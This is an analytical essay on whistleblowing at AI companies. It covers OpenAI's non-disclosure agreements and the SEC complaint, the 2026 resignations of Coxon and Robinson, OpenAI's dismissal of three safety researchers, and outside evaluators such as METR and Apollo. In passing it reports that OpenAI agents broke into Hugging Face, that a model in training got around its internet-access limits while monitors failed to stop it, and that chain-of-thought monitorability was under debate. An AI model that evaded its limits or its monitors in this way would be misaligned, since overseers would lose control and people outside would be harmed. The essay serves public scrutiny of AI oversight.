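The letter became public in less than two weeks. The whistleblowers gave a copy to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* (ABC News). Grassley's office passed it to The Washington Post (2024), which published its story on 13 July. KKC called the letter "leaked", but issued its own press release the same day with a link to a redacted copy. One of the whistleblowers also spoke to the Post anonymously. The published accounts don't establish whether the whistleblowers had asked the senator's staff to publicise the letter.

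This case would be hard to classify in a survey. The whistleblowers complained to a regulator, but Congress and the public knew about the complaint within weeks, though the original stayed confidential. The sources don't record whether any of them had first objected to the agreements inside OpenAI. The press had already been covering the dispute for a month when the whistleblowers filed, so they can't have expected the SEC to be the first to hear of it.

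The whistleblowers kept their identities secret, and no report describes any punishment. The one who spoke to the Post asked for anonymity out of fear of retaliation. Kohn thinks an anonymous complaint to the SEC, or to the regulator of commodity and futures markets, is the safest way to report a concern about AI, according to Whistleblowers Blog. He represents people who make such complaints, so he has an interest in the matter. His opinion is also about the whistleblower's safety and doesn't address whether either agency could do anything about a dangerous model.

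OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Removing those terms addressed only part of the complaint, which also objected to the consent rule and the waiver of awards.

### Why the SEC could examine the contracts but not the models

An SEC rule forbids companies to impede anyone from communicating with the agency about possible securities violations, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains. A contract can itself violate this rule, so the whistleblowers could attach the agreements to their complaint as evidence. They did not have to show that OpenAI had cheated an investor, or that an employee had wanted to report something and kept quiet.

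OpenAI's promise to change the wording did not necessarily settle the matter. In a 2015 case cited in the letter, the SEC sanctioned KBR, an engineering company, over a restrictive confidentiality statement even though the company had agreed to correct it. The letter's requested remedies also included a fine for each improper agreement and a notice telling all past and current employees that they could report to the SEC, neither of which OpenAI had offered.

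As in Judith's case, the SEC could have acted if OpenAI had misled investors about a safety test, but it had no evident power to stop the release of a risky model that the company had described accurately.

Kohn tried to connect the two subjects. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024), he asked for an investigation of both the agreements and the "underlying issues or misconduct" that they might have deterred employees from disclosing. The letter to Gensler added that President Biden's 2023 executive order made every federal agency responsible for reducing the risks of AI. The order is a reason for the SEC to prioritize AI companies when it enforces its own rules. It doesn't make an unsafe model a securities violation, because an executive order can only direct how agencies use the powers that Congress has given them.

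Even if the complaint had fully succeeded, its effect on safety would therefore have been limited. An employee could have told the SEC about possible securities violations without asking the company first, but the rule would not have protected her if she had shown a newspaper the results of a virus test.

Kohn told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not find out whether an investigation had begun. According to AIWI, nobody has publicly disclosed any action since.

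### How legislators and commentators responded

No published poll appears to have measured public opinion of Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, the letter's signers or the SEC complainants. One LessWrong user wrote that the news about his equity had made Kokotajlo "a bit of a heroic figure on Twitter", but this is one person's impression of a self-selected audience.

Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many employees had asked permission to give information to federal authorities. The answer to the last question would show whether the consent rule had ever been used. But a low number could mean either that few employees had anything to report or that the rule had deterred them from asking.

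In a July letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five senators had already asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research, a question the SEC had no obvious authority to ask. The senators cited newspaper and magazine reports on the open letter, the SEC complaint and the 2023 breach. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan also cited the New York Times report on the open letter when they wrote to Altman. These legislators learned of the insiders' claims at least partly through journalists, even where the insiders had originally reported to the board or a regulator.

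Commentators disagreed about the open letter. Russell, who had endorsed it, called it "quite brave and effective". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signers accused the company of recklessness without offering many details. This is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence of danger, because the letter gave readers almost nothing to check. The signers said confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving details, but readers could believe this and still not know how dangerous the models were.

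OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published that October, states that employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI published the policy after the damaging row over the agreements, and criticises it for sending reports through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company. AIWI also credits the case with influencing Grassley's federal bill and California's SB 53. This is plausible, since both deal with restrictive contracts or dangers that break no law, but AIWI campaigns for such laws and other events also contributed to them.

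### Why the company moved faster on the agreements

OpenAI gave way on Kokotajlo's equity within a day of the Vox article, while the other disclosures produced slower or less certain results. The open letter also went straight to the public, with more signers and famous supporters, but OpenAI's spokesperson answered it by defending what the company already did, so these cases don't show that the press is the most effective route.

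The claims differed in how easily an outsider could check them. A reporter who has the exit agreement can read the clause about equity, and the company can hardly deny its own contract. Checking Aschenbrenner's claim that security was inadequate requires access to the company's systems and a judgement about who might attack them. The open letter's warning about losing control of AI is about events that have not happened.

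Some concessions were also much easier for the company to make than others. Altman could drop a clause in a day without delaying a product, whereas better security or slower development would have taken money and time. If the SEC whistleblowers had taken the same agreements only to the newspapers, the company might have replied just as quickly. If Aschenbrenner had given his memo to Vox, the company could have answered that he was wrong about its security, and readers would have had no contract to check that answer against.

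## Resignations and dismissals at AI companies in autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and David Robinson left OpenAI about three weeks later, and both warned the public. In the same two months, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had worked with outside safety researchers, in a dispute over how they had handled information. The dispute is partly about their contact with an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that an AI company lets examine its models or incidents.

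### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He had worked for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him as writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press "express fear privately".

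Coxon's thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates at length, is mostly judgment and contains no document, test result or description of an unreleased model. The closest it comes to inside information is his claim that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart, while people at Anthropic understood them but raced anyway because they expected nobody else to behave responsibly. Readers couldn't check what unnamed executives had told him in private.

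*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon replied publicly that Coxon was correct. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Because Hubinger gave his name and still worked there, his reply is good evidence that senior staff hold the fears Coxon described. It is much weaker evidence that the fears are justified, since both men could be sincere and wrong.

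Press reports don't establish whether Coxon had raised his concerns inside Anthropic first. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere but believed that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. An internal report might have achieved little, because a compliance department can't arrange either of those.

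Anthropic did not comment immediately. Within days its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed "pacing", which means slowing the most advanced development so that safety research can keep up. Coxon may have hastened this, but Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July.

Coxon's finances came up in November during a public conversation at Stanford University, which NDTV described in *I Like Money, Bro*. He had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, but he still held shares in OpenAI. The political scientist Robert Reich asked whether keeping them undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and said he liked money.

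Coxon's shares in OpenAI are a poor reason to disbelieve him. The slowdown he wants would probably make them less valuable, so he has a financial reason to keep quiet. A sceptic could reply that talk of all-powerful AI attracts investors, an objection Coxon had anticipated by writing that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Giving the shares away might improve what people think of his character, but it wouldn't change how dangerous AI is.

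He also told the Stanford audience that he was unsure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more effect by staying to do safety research. After resigning, he could speak freely about what he already knew but could no longer see what Anthropic did next.

### David Robinson's essay on leaving OpenAI

Robinson resigned around the start of October and explained why in The Atlantic. He was well placed to compare what OpenAI had promised with what it did, because he had led the writing of the safety reports it publishes with its major models. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* adds that he oversaw these reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company assesses and manages dangerous capabilities.

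Robinson criticised OpenAI's culture, writing in passages quoted by Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems once it is in use and then fixes them. Robinson argued that this trial and error makes some accidents almost certain, and that they will become more serious as models improve.

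*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) leads with Robinson's comparison of AI companies with nuclear power stations, whose designers add layers of protection so that one worker's mistake doesn't become a disaster. Robinson wanted companies to draw on the safety expertise of other fields. He also wanted new science, before anyone builds much more capable systems, to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

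OpenAI had already publicly reported Robinson's two main examples. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face. In the other incident, a model in training got around limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. Readers could therefore accept his facts without trusting him. They had to rely on his experience only for his interpretation that the failures came from the company's habits and would recur.

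The available accounts don't establish which concerns Robinson had raised inside OpenAI either. J. Nathan Matias (2026), who knows him, assumed that Robinson had given up on internal change. Matias called him principled and pragmatic, and wrote that people should take notice when he "decides a problem is too endemic to solve from the inside". Brotzeller and colleagues would expect a good opinion of the person to make the public route look like a last resort, and Matias's reaction fits that, though it is only one admirer's.

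OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding its monitoring and its work with outside evaluators. In the reported statement, it did not accuse Robinson of misconduct or question his motives. He had published no company secrets, so OpenAI had little reason to do either, but his criticism also gave officials nothing specific to investigate.

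### How the dismissed researchers worked with outsiders

The most detailed account of the OpenAI dismissals is in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Much of the dispute stems from the technical question of whether people will still be able to read how an AI model reasons. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a 2025 paper they led before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak argued that developers should preserve this view into a model's decisions. Wang and leaders from several AI companies were co-authors.

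In the summer of 2026, some AI staff were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less of their reasoning down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal.

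Balesni says he discussed the new proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Korbak's job included serving as OpenAI's technical point of contact for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI let METR examine internal records after the Hugging Face incident. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

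METR contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was now working on an investigation that OpenAI had approved while also campaigning about model designs, which are among the company's most closely guarded secrets. A message to him could be about either the investigation or the campaign.

METR's report, published in late August, revealed the scale of the attack. It shocked Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic about two weeks later.

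### The leak investigation and the first report

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak.

Security officers called in several employees and asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the officers suspected Greenblatt of being behind the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

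The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal first reported them. OpenAI declined to name the three then. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes that first report, in which unnamed sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI confirmed only that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It added that the misconduct went further than sharing information with one outside group, and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns.

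### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

The three researchers answered with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They posted it on X on 8 October but seem to have sent it to the company first. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that a staff memo from 7 October had already expressed agreement with their recommendations.

The fired OpenAI safety researchers denied being The Information's source, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond their jobs, and that they had discussed those dealings with board members and senior executives. They urged OpenAI to let outside evaluators work inside the company as promised, to keep its models monitorable and to support open discussion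 with other safety researchers. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes their fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving evaluators less access.

Each researcher also described the reason OpenAI had given:

- Korbak wrote that the company told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
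- Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.
- Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had received access for recruiting work and IT had not removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake in September, reported it immediately and told nobody else what it contained.

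OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

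### What is documented and what is alleged

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an investigation. Neither disputes that Korbak had worked with METR on the company's behalf or that he used Signal. They disagree about almost everything that would show whether the dismissals were fair:

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the company dismiss them? | They repeatedly broke rules on sensitive information | They put safety first and worked with outside groups |
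| Did they mishandle confidential information? | Yes, and not only in their work with an evaluator | No, they never shared it with anyone outside |
| Why does Signal matter? | It was not approved, but was not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice |
| What did Wang do wrong? | The access to the inbox was not itself the problem | She opened one sensitive email by accident |
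| Did OpenAI explain its decision? | It keeps such matters private | It gave them no written explanation of what they had mishandled |

OpenAI's October statements did not identify the information, the recipient or the rule. The researchers' denial is also less precise than it sounds. METR's investigation depended on internal records, so Korbak presumably means that he shared nothing beyond what OpenAI had authorised. The dispute would then be about how much OpenAI had authorised, and only the company's instructions to him and the messages themselves, some of which have been deleted, could settle that.

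Greenblatt told the Journal that he was not the source of any confidential information in The Information's story, and that he never gives such information to reporters. His denial similarly leaves open whether someone at OpenAI told him more than they should have.

Several facts make OpenAI's account plausible. A news site had published what looked like details of a secret design, and any company would want to find the source. The Free Press Journal reported that someone had allegedly bugged meetings at OpenAI the same summer. The three had also criticised the company in public for some time without losing their jobs. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Wang's support for pacing alone can hardly have been the reason, because more than a thousand AI company staff, including Pachocki, had signed the same statement.

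Other facts favour the researchers. Two of them say that the company's verbal explanations mentioned their contact with safety organisations, which was partly or wholly their job. OpenAI has said that Wang's access was not the problem, but has not publicly explained what was. OpenAI's agreement with the letter's recommendations doesn't settle the matter because, as Mowshowitz points out, the company would have expressed support whether or not it was sincere.

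Both accounts could also be partly true. An employee can break a rule that the company usually overlooks, and the company can enforce it because the employee has become a nuisance. It is not public whether some of the other employees investigators interviewed had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, which would make the dismissals look more like retaliation. Nor is it public whether OpenAI had dismissed people with no history of raising safety concerns for the same conduct, which would make its explanation much stronger.

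### How critics and Congress responded

Mowshowitz wrote that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, while OpenAI's staff stayed silent. He thought it reasonable to be sceptical of OpenAI because of its record, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024. He also accepted that outsiders couldn't tell whether the alleged breach was serious or a pretext, and that OpenAI might have good legal reasons for not explaining itself. The people he quotes include former OpenAI employees and admirers of the three researchers, so their opinions are a poor guide to the public's. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* mentions a national poll, but the result it gives is about the speed of AI development, not this dispute.

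Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, used the case to argue against self-regulation in a Fortune commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. The piece is advocacy, and the three describe themselves as people who help AI whistleblowers speak out. They noted that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator. In their summary, OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. This is effective rhetoric, but it omits OpenAI's claim that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with the evaluator. The timing also proves little, because the leak investigation had begun before the accord.

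METR declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked. METR and Redwood later told the Journal only that they take confidentiality seriously. By then, METR had hired Greenblatt. Balesni and Korbak gave their first interview on 23 October. They still said that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests (Roose and Newton, 2026, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*).

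Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of 13 November. These are the right questions, but the House members had already called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers". That label fits the researchers' internal warnings better than their contact with outsiders, because they say they disclosed nothing without permission.

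The lawmakers also wrote, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees reported the problem internally to people with the power to act and turned out to be right, but their warning did not prevent the breach.

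In late October, OpenAI said that in a replay of the incident, its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that better monitoring could have helped, though an attack is easier to spot after engineers have studied it.

### Why an outside evaluator is a fourth route

A conversation with METR is not an internal report, a regulatory report or a press disclosure. METR doesn't belong to the company, it has no legal power to demand records or stop a release, and evaluators normally promise to keep much of what they learn secret.

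An employee might report to an evaluator because its staff have expertise that state officials may lack. If Judith told an evaluator that her company had stopped its virus tests too soon, its staff would probably understand her concern in an afternoon and might be able to rerun the tests. If they confirmed her result, the public could believe it without knowing her name or motives.

But evaluators depend on the company's consent. Unlike an inspector with legal powers, they can't insist on seeing a document, and they may not be invited back if they ask too many awkward questions. METR may have had good reasons to say nothing about the dismissals, such as not knowing what OpenAI had found, but any evaluator in its position has a reason to avoid a public quarrel with the company.

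The company also decides which conversations it has authorised. It can appoint an employee to help an evaluator and later conclude that he shared too much or used the wrong app. The employee cannot be confident that the law protects him, because California's SB 53 does not name evaluators as recipients of disclosures. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If so, evaluators will learn less even where their formal access is unchanged.

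Written rules would help, though they might not have helped these three. In October, Anthropic announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. It told employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures, which it considered too likely to leak. Anthropic employees therefore know roughly what they may share with METR. But an employee worried, as Balesni was, that a new architecture will hide a model's reasoning could not discuss the most important subject with METR staff.

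### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The dismissals had not ended the company's work with METR, the worst outcome feared in the letter. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than Altman promised in September, when he agreed to match Anthropic.

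Apollo has published its terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any cuts affect its conclusions.

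Apollo, the evaluator, can't publish information based on its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal.

If Judith's company had an evaluator on the same terms, the evaluator could check her claim about the virus tests by repeating them more persistently, then publish its findings without the dangerous details. But if she reported instead that a manager had cut the tests short to meet a launch date, the evaluator could publish this only with the company's agreement, unless a document or another source confirmed it. Asking for that agreement would reveal that somebody had talked, and the company might soon work out who.
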